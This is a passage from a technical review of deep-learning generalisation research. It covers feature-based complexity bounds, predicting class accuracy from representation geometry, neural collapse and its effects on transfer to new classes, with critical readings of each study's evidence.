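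The published figures are estimates rather than guarantees, partly because they leave out α, δ₁ and δ₂. The minimal depth is also defined over all possible weights, while training a network can only show that a certain depth is enough. If the estimate of the minimal depth is too high, the bound comes out too low. Anyone who has the second half of the images can also measure the error on it directly. The bound is therefore more useful as an explanation than as a forecast. The explanation is that a network that needs little depth to fit the true labels can't also be fitting many wrong ones.

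### A bound from the directions the features use

*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) uses the features of every layer and calculates a separate complexity for each trained network, whereas many classical bounds assign the same complexity to all networks of one architecture. Li and Xu first choose a probability distribution over networks without looking at the training data. The pointwise dimension is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a network drawn from this distribution behaves like the trained one to within a tolerance ε. A probability of one in a thousand gives a dimension of 6.9, and one in a million gives 13.8.

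Each layer multiplies the features by its weights, so if the features hardly extend in some direction, changing the weights along that direction hardly changes the output. Many different weights then give almost the same network, so the probability is higher and the dimension is lower.

Nobody can compute this probability directly for a large network, so Li and Xu proved that the pointwise dimension is never larger than another quantity, the Riemannian dimension. Apart from small logarithmic terms, it is

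Σ (d_l + d_{l−1}) · d_eff(l)

summed over all layers l. Here d_{l−1} and d_l are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the layer, and d_eff(l) measures how many directions the incoming features use. To calculate it, one takes the eigenvalues of the matrix F Fᵀ, where the columns of F are the features of all training images. An eigenvalue λ below a threshold λ₀ counts for nothing, and one above it counts for ½ log(4λ/λ₀). A direction exactly at the threshold therefore adds 0.69, and one with an eigenvalue 100 times as large adds 3.0.

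The term with d_l measures the information needed to specify the weights along the directions in use, and the term with d_{l−1} measures the information needed to specify the directions themselves. The second term is needed because the distribution over networks has to be fixed before training. Take a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and a million weights. If its features use ten directions, each 100 times above the threshold, the layer adds 2,000 × 10 × 3.0 = 60,000 to the total.

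The gap between test loss and training loss is then at most about √(Riemannian dimension/n), where n is the total number of training images. The theorem covers fully connected networks, with losses between 0 and 1. Li and Xu tested it on such networks with nine hidden layers, and also on ResNets, which they treated as fully connected for the calculation. The last column below follows from their figures if we ignore constants and the tolerance:

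| Network | Parameters | Measured gap in error | Riemannian dimension | √(dimension/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, width 64, MNIST | 6.0 million | 2.05% | 64 million | 33 |
| Fully connected, width 4,096, MNIST | 115 million | 2.10% | 48 million | 28 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.27 million | 7.5% | 8.8 million | 13 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 5.8% | 2.6 million | 7 |

A gap can't exceed 1, so none of these values limits the error. In three of the four networks, the dimension is larger than the number of parameters. In the two largest networks, however, it is hundreds of times smaller than the VC dimension, a classical measure of complexity. It also falls as the networks grow, while the VC dimension rises.

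It is less clear whether the dimension tracks the actual gap. Li and Xu's figures give a correlation of 0.88 between dimension and gap across the six ResNets they trained, but 0.14 across the seven fully connected networks, the only ones the theorem covers. They trained all the networks on correct labels, so the experiments don't show whether random labels would raise the dimension.

The ResNet values are also hard to interpret. To save memory, Li and Xu approximated the features with random projections, which can detect at most one direction for every eight coordinates. In ResNet-20, the counts they list for five depths all equal this limit, so the true dimension may be higher. The counts also depend on the threshold, which varies with the size of the weights and with a tolerance that Li and Xu chose separately for each network. The input images are the same for all six ResNets, yet the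 count for these images is 384 in ResNet-20 and zero in ResNet-110. A low count therefore doesn't always mean that the features have contracted. The fully connected networks are a clearer case, because their last hidden layer used 12 to 14 directions whether it had 64 coordinates or 4,096.

Low rank may also matter less for accuracy than the theory suggests. *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* found that training favours low-rank weight matrices, but that this bias has a "noticeable, yet marginal" effect on test performance.

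The deeper difficulty is getting from training images to new ones. The version of the theorem that needs no special condition uses the features of both, and nobody knows the features of all possible new images. To calculate the dimension from the training images alone, Li and Xu have to assume that the features of new images hardly vary in directions where the training features hardly vary, and don't vary much more than the training features in other directions. They leave deriving this from simpler properties of the features as an open problem. They therefore assume a large part of what an explanation of generalisation should provide, as Han, Adilova and colleagues do in their flatness theory.

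### Calculating accuracy from class means and spread

Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, aim to calculate accuracy rather than bound it. They replace the final classifier with a simpler rule called prototype classification. After standardising every feature coordinate, they give each class a unit vector pointing towards its mean and assign each image to the class whose vector has the largest dot product with the image's features. Unlike the nearest-class-mean rule, this one ignores how far each class mean lies from the origin.

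For images of a class k, the accuracy depends on four quantities:

- R, the class radius: the typical distance of an image from its class mean, divided by the length of that mean.
- σ_μ²: the share of the within-class variance that lies along the mean of class μ. For the class's own mean, this is σ_k².
- g_μ: the cosine between the means of classes k and μ.
- ρ_μ: the correlation between an image's deviation along its own class mean and its deviation along the mean of class μ.

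If we divide all scores by the length of the class mean, an image has a score of 1 + Rσ_k s_k for its own class and g_μ + Rσ_μ s_μ for class μ. The numbers s_k and s_μ vary from image to image, with mean 0 and variance 1. The rule makes an error whenever the score of another class is higher. If the s values are Gaussian, and those of the other classes are independent of each other once s_k is known, the accuracy for class k is

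E_z ∏ Φ( [(σ_k − ρ_μσ_μ)z + (1 − g_μ)/R] / [σ_μ√(1 − ρ_μ²)] )

The product runs over the rival classes μ, Φ(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below u, and E_z is the average over a standard Gaussian variable z.

Suppose there is only one rival, with R = 1.5, σ_k = 0.24, σ_μ = 0.12, g_μ = 0.29 and ρ_μ = 0. These are close to the average values for the strongest rival in DINOv3 7B, a large vision model trained without labels. The correct score leads by 0.71 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(0.24² + 0.12²) = 0.40. The lead is positive for 96% of the images.

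If the images were just as spread out but in random directions, σ_k and σ_μ would both be about 1/64, because DINOv3 7B has 4,096 features. The standard deviation of the lead would be 0.033, and an error would require the lead to fall 21 standard deviations below its average. A class can therefore be wider than the length of its own mean and still cause no errors, as long as it doesn't spread towards other class means.

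Avidan and colleagues confirmed this on ImageNet by randomly rotating each class's deviations from its mean. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100% although the radius and the class means stayed the same, so the errors depend on the direction of the deviations. The rotation can't be used to fix these errors, because choosing the right one for an image requires knowing its class. The result supports measures such as the separation fuzziness, which count within-class variation only along the directions that separate the means.

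The radius alone predicted accuracy poorly. Among 89 classes with a radius between 1.2 and 1.3, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%. Only a few competing classes mattered for any one class. When only the six competing classes along whose means a class varied most were included, accuracy was within 3% of its value with all 1,000 classes. The main competing classes for leopards were snow leopards, jaguars and cheetahs. For king crabs, they were other crabs and plates.

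### Predicted and measured accuracy

The formula alone is too optimistic. For 15 vision models on ImageNet, it gives an average accuracy of 87.6%, while the measured average is 81.2%. Large deviations towards rival classes are more common in real features than in a Gaussian distribution. To correct for this, Avidan and colleagues multiply all radii in a model by one factor λ, chosen so that the predictions fit the measured accuracies of its classes as closely as possible. With 20 rivals per class, the results include:

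| Model | λ | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Correlation across classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 1.25 | 95.2% | 94.3% | 0.954 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.23 | 87.1% | 86.1% | 0.936 |
| DINOv3 7B | 1.32 | 86.1% | 85.5% | 0.951 |
| CLIP-L | 1.11 | 80.4% | 79.2% | 0.936 |
| DINOv3 S | 1.11 | 71.0% | 70.6% | 0.944 |

The close match between the averages is weak evidence, since λ was fitted to the same accuracies. The correlations across the 1,000 classes are much stronger, because a single factor can't produce the pattern of easy and hard classes. The typical error for a single class was 4.7 percentage points. The correlations were similar for 18 language models and 3 audio models.

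Across all 36 models, λ had a correlation of 0.90 with a measure of how common large deviations are. It might therefore be possible to calculate λ without knowing the accuracy, but this wasn't done for the published predictions.

The formula uses the geometry of a set of images to predict accuracy on those same images. Each ImageNet class had about 1,300 images, which matches the training set, and ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B had been trained on labelled ImageNet images. Avidan and colleagues argue that separate test images matter little for prototype classification, because the rule performs near chance when the labels are shuffled. This argument holds if the features are already fixed. But Zhu and colleagues showed that a network trained on shuffled labels can collapse its training images around the wrong class means. The rule would then be almost perfect on those images and useless on new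 ones.

From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 transformer, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 85.5%. The cosine between a class mean and that of its strongest rival fell from 0.57 to 0.29, and the spread along the class's own mean grew from 1.06 to 2.01 times the spread along the rival's. The radius doesn't explain the gain. The largest model had a radius of 1.50, and the next largest was equally accurate with 1.29. In the Qwen3 language models, the radius grew from 1.98 to 2.20 while accuracy rose from 41% to 57%. Each family has only six models, and many other properties change with size.

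### Ranking ImageNet classifiers

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from 13 families. They had between 1.2 and 306 million parameters and accuracies between 58.1% and 85.8%. The main measure is the effective dimension, calculated from the variances λ_i along the principal components:

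(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

Four equal variances give an effective dimension of 4, while variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.06. Yadav calculated the effective dimension from 2,000 images, pooling all classes and using no labels. A second measure, total compression, is the logarithm of the ratio of the last layer's effective dimension to the first layer's, so it is negative if the dimension falls.

Larger models tend to be more accurate, so Yadav also calculated partial correlations. These remove the part of each measure, and of accuracy, that a straight line through the logarithm of the number of parameters can predict, and then correlate what remains:

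| Measure | ImageNet | ImageNet, size removed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, size removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension of the last layer | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Total compression | −0.65 | −0.71 | −0.64 | −0.72 |
| Number of layers | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The value of 0.75 highlighted in the abstract comes from the transfer test on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, total compression had the stronger relationship with accuracy.

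A higher effective dimension in the last layer went with higher accuracy here, while Ansuini and colleagues had found fewer errors in networks with a lower intrinsic dimension. Both results can be right, because a high effective dimension can mean that the class means are well spread out. If 1,000 classes collapsed to the points of a simplex, each class would have no spread, but the variance would be equal in 999 directions, so the effective dimension would be 999. For ten classes, it would be 9. In 11 networks that Yadav trained on CIFAR-10, the effective dimension rose from 1.9 in the least accurate (84.0%) to 4.2 in the most accurate (95.3%).

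The result for total compression probably reflects differences in the first layer as much as compression itself. More accurate models ended with a higher dimension but also had a larger drop from first layer to last, so they must generally have started higher. The dimension of the first layer depends strongly on its design, which differs between families. Yadav controlled for model size but not for family, depth or training recipe. The number of layers alone predicted accuracy almost as well. The 52 models also came from only 13 families, and models in a family share most of their design, so they amount to fewer than 52 independent observations.

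Yadav also claims that the relationship is causal. Adding noise to the features lowered accuracy, with correlations of −0.91 to −0.99 depending on the type of noise. But noise destroys information about the image as well as changing the effective dimension. Yadav also tried the opposite intervention, keeping only the principal components that cover 95% of the variance, which changed accuracy by an average of −0.03 percentage points in three networks. This shows that the discarded directions were unimportant, but it doesn't show that better geometry makes a network more accurate.

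### Warning signs for new classes

Measures associated with high accuracy on the classes a network was trained on may not be associated with high accuracy on other data. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for measures of a network's features on CIFAR-10 images that predict poor results on classes it has never seen. They trained networks of five architectures on CIFAR-10, varying the depth, optimizer, learning rate and weight decay. To test each network on other classes, such as those of CIFAR-100, they fitted a new linear classifier to its last-layer features. Some networks did much worse than others on the new classes, although their training and test accuracies on CIFAR-10 were nearly identical.

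The best warning signs came from a later version of the manifold theory of Chung and colleagues. It gives the number of random directions onto which one can project the features and still separate the classes with a flat boundary half of the time:

N_crit = P · D / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²))

P is the number of classes, and D and R are the effective dimension and radius of the class manifolds, calculated from their anchor points. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the classes easier to separate. With R = 1 and Ψ = 0.5, D = 20 gives 20 directions per class and D = 10 gives 10.

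A lower dimension therefore makes the original classes easier to separate, but lower dimension and lower utility each predicted worse results on new classes. Chou and colleagues found that these measures correlated much more strongly with accuracy on new classes than accuracy on the original classes did. They suggest that the networks had become too specialised.

They then tested the warning signs on 20 architectures for which PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet, but where the older weights had a higher manifold dimension and utility, they tended to do better on other datasets. Unlike Yadav's comparison, this one holds the architecture fixed. The two versions still differ in training recipe, regularisation and image preprocessing, any of which could change both the geometry and the results on new classes. The measures can therefore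 help someone choose between two sets of weights, but the comparison doesn't show that raising the dimension would improve transfer.

### Contraction and loss of information

According to the information bottleneck claim, networks work on new images because training makes them discard information about the input that they don't need to predict the label. Later work disputed that ordinary training does this, partly because whether a network discards that information depends on its nonlinearity.

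Many researchers expected that networks whose features lose more information about the input would also pull examples of the same class closer together. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 500 models with eight architectures and five datasets of images and text. The researchers measured information as mutual information, which is how much the features reveal about the input. It is infinite in an ordinary network with continuous features, because features can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. They therefore used networks that add random noise to their features or multiply their features by random noise.

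Noise can hide the differences between images of a class without bringing their features together, so the two kinds of compression can differ. Suppose the images of a class vary with standard deviation a along one coordinate, and the network adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation b. If the variation is also Gaussian, the feature carries ½ log₂(1 + a²/b²) bits of information about which image it came from. This is 0.007 bits both when a = 1 and b = 10 and when a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, but the class is 100 times narrower in the second case. If the class means stay where they are, the class is tightly contracted only in that case.

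Experiments on trained models confirmed that low mutual information doesn't reliably mean tight classes. The relationship was curved, and its direction reversed under some training settings. Adilova and colleagues also point to reversible networks, whose inputs can be reconstructed from their features. These networks have little capacity to collapse, yet they classify new images about as well as the best ordinary networks.

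The researchers had to vary the regularisation to get models that differed enough in both information and contraction, so some models slightly overfitted and others slightly underfitted. They suspect that generalisation influences both measures and so creates part of the relationship between them, but they leave this for future experiments.

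## What is lost when a class is contracted

Images of the same class can have very similar features without having identical ones, and a later classifier may still be able to use the differences, however small. If the features are identical, no later classifier can tell the images apart.

### Ten classes under five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and deer with trucks, and training a ResNet-18 on only the five new labels. The network collapsed by the usual measures. Its fuzziness fell towards zero, and the means of the five merged classes approached a simplex.

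Inside each merged class, however, the images still formed two clusters, one for each original class. The clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the data. To find out how much of the original labelling they preserved, Yang and colleagues:

1. reduced the features of each merged class to two coordinates with t-SNE, a method that keeps neighbouring points together;
2. split the points into two clusters without using the original labels;
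3. trained a linear classifier on the full features to predict which of the ten clusters an image belonged to;
4. matched the clusters to the original classes in whichever way gave the best score, and tested the classifier on the CIFAR-10 test images.

The accuracy was above 93%, about the same as for a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The researchers had to supply the number of clusters and used the true labels to name each cluster, but that is very little information compared with the labels of 10,000 test images.

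The original classes appeared early in training, and the features moved towards the merged labels later. The same happened when Yang and colleagues randomly split every class in two and trained on 20 labels. The features first formed ten clusters, and traces of these remained at the end.

How well a network separates the hidden classes depends on how different they look. CIFAR-100 comes with 20 official groups of five similar classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on these groups, bicycles and motorcycles blended together but stayed apart from buses and trains, and crabs blended with lobsters. When Yang and colleagues formed the 20 groups at random, the classes within a group separated much better. Separation also depends on the architecture. When trained on the merged CIFAR-10 labels, ResNets and DenseNets kept the hidden classes apart, but VGGs did not.

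### How a small difference can carry a class

Suppose two merged classes have means at −10 and 10 along a first coordinate. Each contains two original classes, centred at −0.1 and 0.1 along a second coordinate, and the images scatter around these centres with a standard deviation of 0.02 in that coordinate only. The within-class variance is about 0.01 and the between-class variance is 100, so the ratio of traces is about 0.0001, a hundredth of the threshold Rupa used for collapse. The fuzziness is exactly zero because the merged means don't differ along the second coordinate.

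But the two original classes are ten standard deviations apart. A boundary halfway between them would misclassify fewer than one image in a million, and a linear classifier can draw it with a large enough weight on the second coordinate. Whether one can still divide a class depends on the distance between the clusters inside it relative to their spread. The measures of collapse don't take this ratio into account.

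This is consistent with the averaging argument, in which the variation within a class is zero at the minimum of the loss. Real training stops before reaching that minimum, and the remaining variation still follows the structure of the images.

Yang and colleagues proved that such clusters can form in a simple network with one hidden layer, where only that layer's weights are trained. Their data come from four Gaussian clusters with centres at right angles to each other, two labelled +1 and two labelled −1. After enough steps of gradient descent, the hidden features of two points from the same cluster are much closer together than those of two points from different clusters with the same label.

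The hidden units specialise during training. At each step, a unit's alignment with a cluster centre grows roughly in proportion to the square of its current alignment. A unit that starts with an alignment of 0.2 with the first cluster and 0.1 with the second therefore grows about four times as fast towards the first. Another unit may start more aligned with the second cluster and grow faster towards that one. As a result, the two clusters end up activating different units, although both sets of units push the output towards +1.

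The theorem requires far more coordinates than the cube of the number of examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the theorem would apply only to a set of far fewer than 15 images. The theorem also uses a simplified loss that resembles the usual one only while the outputs are small. It therefore explains how the clusters form early in training, but not why they persist through the terminal phase.

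### What complete collapse would cost

Hui and colleagues give a counting argument for the worst case. Suppose a network learns to divide the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, and maps every image, including new ones, to one of two points. A classifier that uses only these points can give each one a single label. It will be right for at most one class in each group of five, so its accuracy on the ten original classes can't exceed 20%.

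By the same count, collapse onto five points would have limited Yang and colleagues' network to 50% accuracy. It reached 93%, so it was far from complete collapse in this sense. The argument also assumes that new images collapse, but Hui and colleagues themselves found that they don't.

They then tested whether partial collapse is also harmful. They pre-trained a ResNet-18 on 20,000 images from eight CIFAR-10 classes, labelled only as objects (airplane, automobile, ship, truck) or animals (bird, cat, frog, horse), and saved the network at several points along the way. They fine-tuned each saved version by training all its weights on another 10,000 images to distinguish the eight classes.

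The more the saved version had collapsed on its training images, the lower its final accuracy on the eight classes. A fully connected network on MNIST, pre-trained to tell odd digits from even ones, showed the same pattern.

The more collapsed versions had generally also trained longer on the two labels, so some other change in their weights could be responsible. Fine-tuning also changed every layer, so the experiment tests the whole network as a starting point, not just its last-layer features. Hui and colleagues left out results for a new linear classifier on frozen features because its accuracy was much worse.

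That seems to conflict with the 93% that Yang and colleagues reported, since they also used a linear classifier on frozen features. The choice of groups is a likely reason. Birds, cats, frogs and horses look more alike than deer and trucks do, and Yang and colleagues found that similar classes blend. Hui and colleagues also merged four classes at a time instead of two.

### Collapse on classes the network has never seen

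Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They study few-shot learning, in which a classifier has to learn new classes from a handful of labelled images each. They measure the contraction of a pair of classes by V, the same ratio of within-class variance to squared distance between the means that Han, Adilova and colleagues later used to suppress collapse. The argument has three steps:

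1. If V is small on m training images per class, it should also be small on new images of the same classes. The error in this step typically shrinks like 1/√m.
2. Now treat the classes themselves as random draws from a large pool. If V is small on average for l training classes, it should also be small for new classes from the same pool. This error shrinks like 1/√l.
3. If the new task has k classes with n labelled images each, the nearest-class-mean rule has an expected error of at most 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n).

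With five new classes and five images of each, the last bound is about 77 times V. The error is therefore at most 7.7% when V is 0.001, but the bound is uninformative when V is above 0.013 because it exceeds 100%.

The second step had a weakness, which the same researchers repaired a year later (Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*). If the pool contains infinitely many classes and the features stay within a bounded region, some class means must lie arbitrarily close together. The average of V can then be infinite even though a task with five random classes would rarely include such a pair. The newer theorem bounds the error on new classes directly. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is at most

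k · V + (k · C/Λ) · (n²/√m + 1/√l)

where V is now the average over the training images, Λ is the smallest distance between two class means, and C grows with the depth of the network, the size of its weights and the length of the inputs. Quadrupling the number of training classes halves the last term, while quadrupling the number of images per class halves the one before it.

The factor n² makes the bound worse as labelled images of the new classes are added, although more images ought to help. Galanti and colleagues think this factor is probably an artefact of the proof, and they describe their bounds as typically loose. In one step, the term that shrinks as the number of classes grows has a constant of 355. Even if every other factor were 1, that term would fall below 1 only with more than 126,000 classes.

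Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 5 to 60 classes from small image datasets, including a subset of ImageNet, then froze the features and fitted a linear classifier to five new classes at a time. During pre-training, V fell on the training images, on new images of the same classes and on the new classes. On the ImageNet subset, their best version classified 61.3% of images correctly after one labelled image per class and 74.7% after five, compared with 20% for guessing.

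Networks pre-trained on more classes contracted those classes less, but they contracted the new classes more and classified them more accurately. This partly agrees with Hui and colleagues, since the networks that had collapsed most on their own training images again did worst on the new task. More classes usually also means more images, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. V also stayed fairly large on the new classes, except on a dataset of handwritten characters, so "collapse" overstates how much most of them contracted.

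### Collapse on the old data and on the new

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, measured collapse separately on the pre-training data and on the new task's data. On the new task, more contraction went with higher accuracy. This held across several networks pre-trained on ImageNet and across the layers of a single ResNet-34, where fuzziness on CIFAR-10 predicted linear-probe accuracy better than layer depth did. This result isn't very surprising, because low fuzziness on the new classes means the frozen features already separate them.

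On the pre-training data, the relationship went the other way. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with different losses, froze them and fitted a linear classifier for CIFAR-10:

| Pre-training loss | Fuzziness divided by K on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.001 | 54.0% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.771 | 71.2% |
| Contrastive, one extra linear layer | 0.792 | 69.9% |
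| Contrastive, two extra nonlinear layers | 2.991 | 79.5% |

The extra layers, called a projection head, sit between the features and the loss during pre-training, and the researchers remove them afterwards.

Less collapse on the old data helps only up to a limit, since an untrained network has very high fuzziness and poor features. In another set of networks, accuracy stopped rising once fuzziness divided by K passed about 1, while in a third it was still rising when that ratio was above 2. Li and colleagues found no general way to locate the limit.

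Their fine-tuning results include an exception to the rule that contraction on the new task helps. When they adapted a ResNet-50 to a dataset of cat and dog breeds, training all the weights lowered the fuzziness divided by K on the training images to 0.12, compared with 1.49 for the frozen features. But accuracy was only 86.3%, while a linear classifier on the frozen features reached 90.9%. Once the network trains on the new images, contraction on them can again reflect fitting the training set rather than good features.

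### The case for entangled classes

Some researchers argue that classes should stay somewhat mixed in the hidden layers. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (2019) calls classes entangled when images of the same class are not much closer together than images of different classes. It measures this using the probability that a neighbour of an image has the same label, when the neighbour is picked at random and closer images are more likely to be picked. Low entanglement doesn't require each class to be a single point, because a class can also form several separate clusters.

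The argument for some entanglement is that many useful features belong to more than one class. Cars and trucks both have wheels, for example, and a network that detects wheels will place them closer together than one that learns each class separately.

In *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2024) tracked how entangled classes were during training. In most experiments, they trained a network with 20 hidden units to tell odd from even digits on 8,192 MNIST images. The two classes first contracted and moved apart, then slowly expanded and moved closer together again. With random labels, the expansion did not occur.

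The classes stopped contracting and began to expand when the network still misclassified about 800 images, which Ciceri and colleagues call stragglers. About 85% of the stragglers were the same when training started from different weights, compared with 9% for random sets of that size. When the stragglers were removed from the training set, the classes contracted steadily throughout training. Removing them also raised the test error much more than removing the same number of random images.

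Fitting the hard images, or stragglers, spreads the classes out, and training on them helps the network classify new images. Removing them takes away both the spreading and what the network could learn from them, so this doesn't show that the spreading itself helps. On very noisy test images, removing them lowered the error. The measurements come from the first hidden layer of small networks, and Ciceri and colleagues report that layers closer to the output behave differently, so the results are compatible with collapse in the last layer.

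### Which differences the next task needs

Much of the disagreement about transfer comes from differences in the new tasks. In the experiments of Galanti and colleagues, the new classes were separate from the old ones. Hui and colleagues tested whether the network could divide its old classes into finer ones, which depends on differences between images of the same class that pre-training did not require the network to keep.

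*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) splits the cross-entropy for detailed labels into the loss for the broad labels plus a term for confusions within each broad class. If a network gives a cat image a probability of 0.9 for "animal" and 0.6 for "cat", the detailed loss is 0.51. Of this, 0.11 comes from uncertainty about "animal" and 0.41 from uncertainty about which animal (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Training only on the labels "animal" and "object" removes the second part, so the loss no longer rewards the network for telling a cat from a horse.

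The number of pre-training classes matters for a similar reason. After full collapse, a network trained on two classes has only one direction for describing any new image, while one trained on 60 has 59. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model trained to match pictures of organisms with about 952,000 taxonomic labels. Differences within a species survived in directions at right angles to the differences between species. The paper attributes this partly to the number of classes and partly to the biological hierarchy in the labels, but doesn't test the two separately.

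Variation within a class need not hurt few-shot learning if it lies in directions that don't affect the decision between classes. For models pre-trained without labels, *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) requires contraction only along the directions that do affect it. This fits Avidan and colleagues' finding that a class can be wide without causing errors.

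The choice of layer may matter just as much. According to *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), losses that separated the ImageNet classes more strongly gave better accuracy on ImageNet but worse frozen features for other tasks. Networks trained with different losses differed noticeably only in their last few layers, and the loss hardly mattered when all the weights were fine-tuned. This agrees with the tunnel effect, in which features taken before the late layers transfer better.

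*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) makes use of this by dividing the work between two parts of a network. The encoder should keep its variation, and a projector placed after it should collapse. Both variants below trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and the transfer error is an average over eight other datasets:

| Classifier weights | Features from | Fuzziness divided by K | Error on the 100 classes | Transfer error |
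|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Encoder | 2.18 | 15.5% | 41.9% |
| Learned | Projector | 0.39 | 12.6% | 66.4% |
| Fixed to a simplex | Encoder | 3.79 | 16.4% | 57.4% |
| Fixed to a simplex | Projector | 0.09 | 13.6% | 84.4% |

In both variants, the collapsed features were slightly better on the original classes and much worse on other datasets. But the encoder with the highest fuzziness transferred worse than the one with a fuzziness of 2.18, so the kind of variation kept matters as well as the amount. Collapse also helped to recognise images that belong to none of the known classes. In the variant with fixed weights, the average error on that task was 69.5% with the projector's collapsed features and 90.6% with the encoder's.

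The loss from collapse can also be small. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) compared features taken before full collapse with features from the end of training. In eight training runs, the earlier features raised accuracy on a new task by an average of only about 0.4 percentage points.
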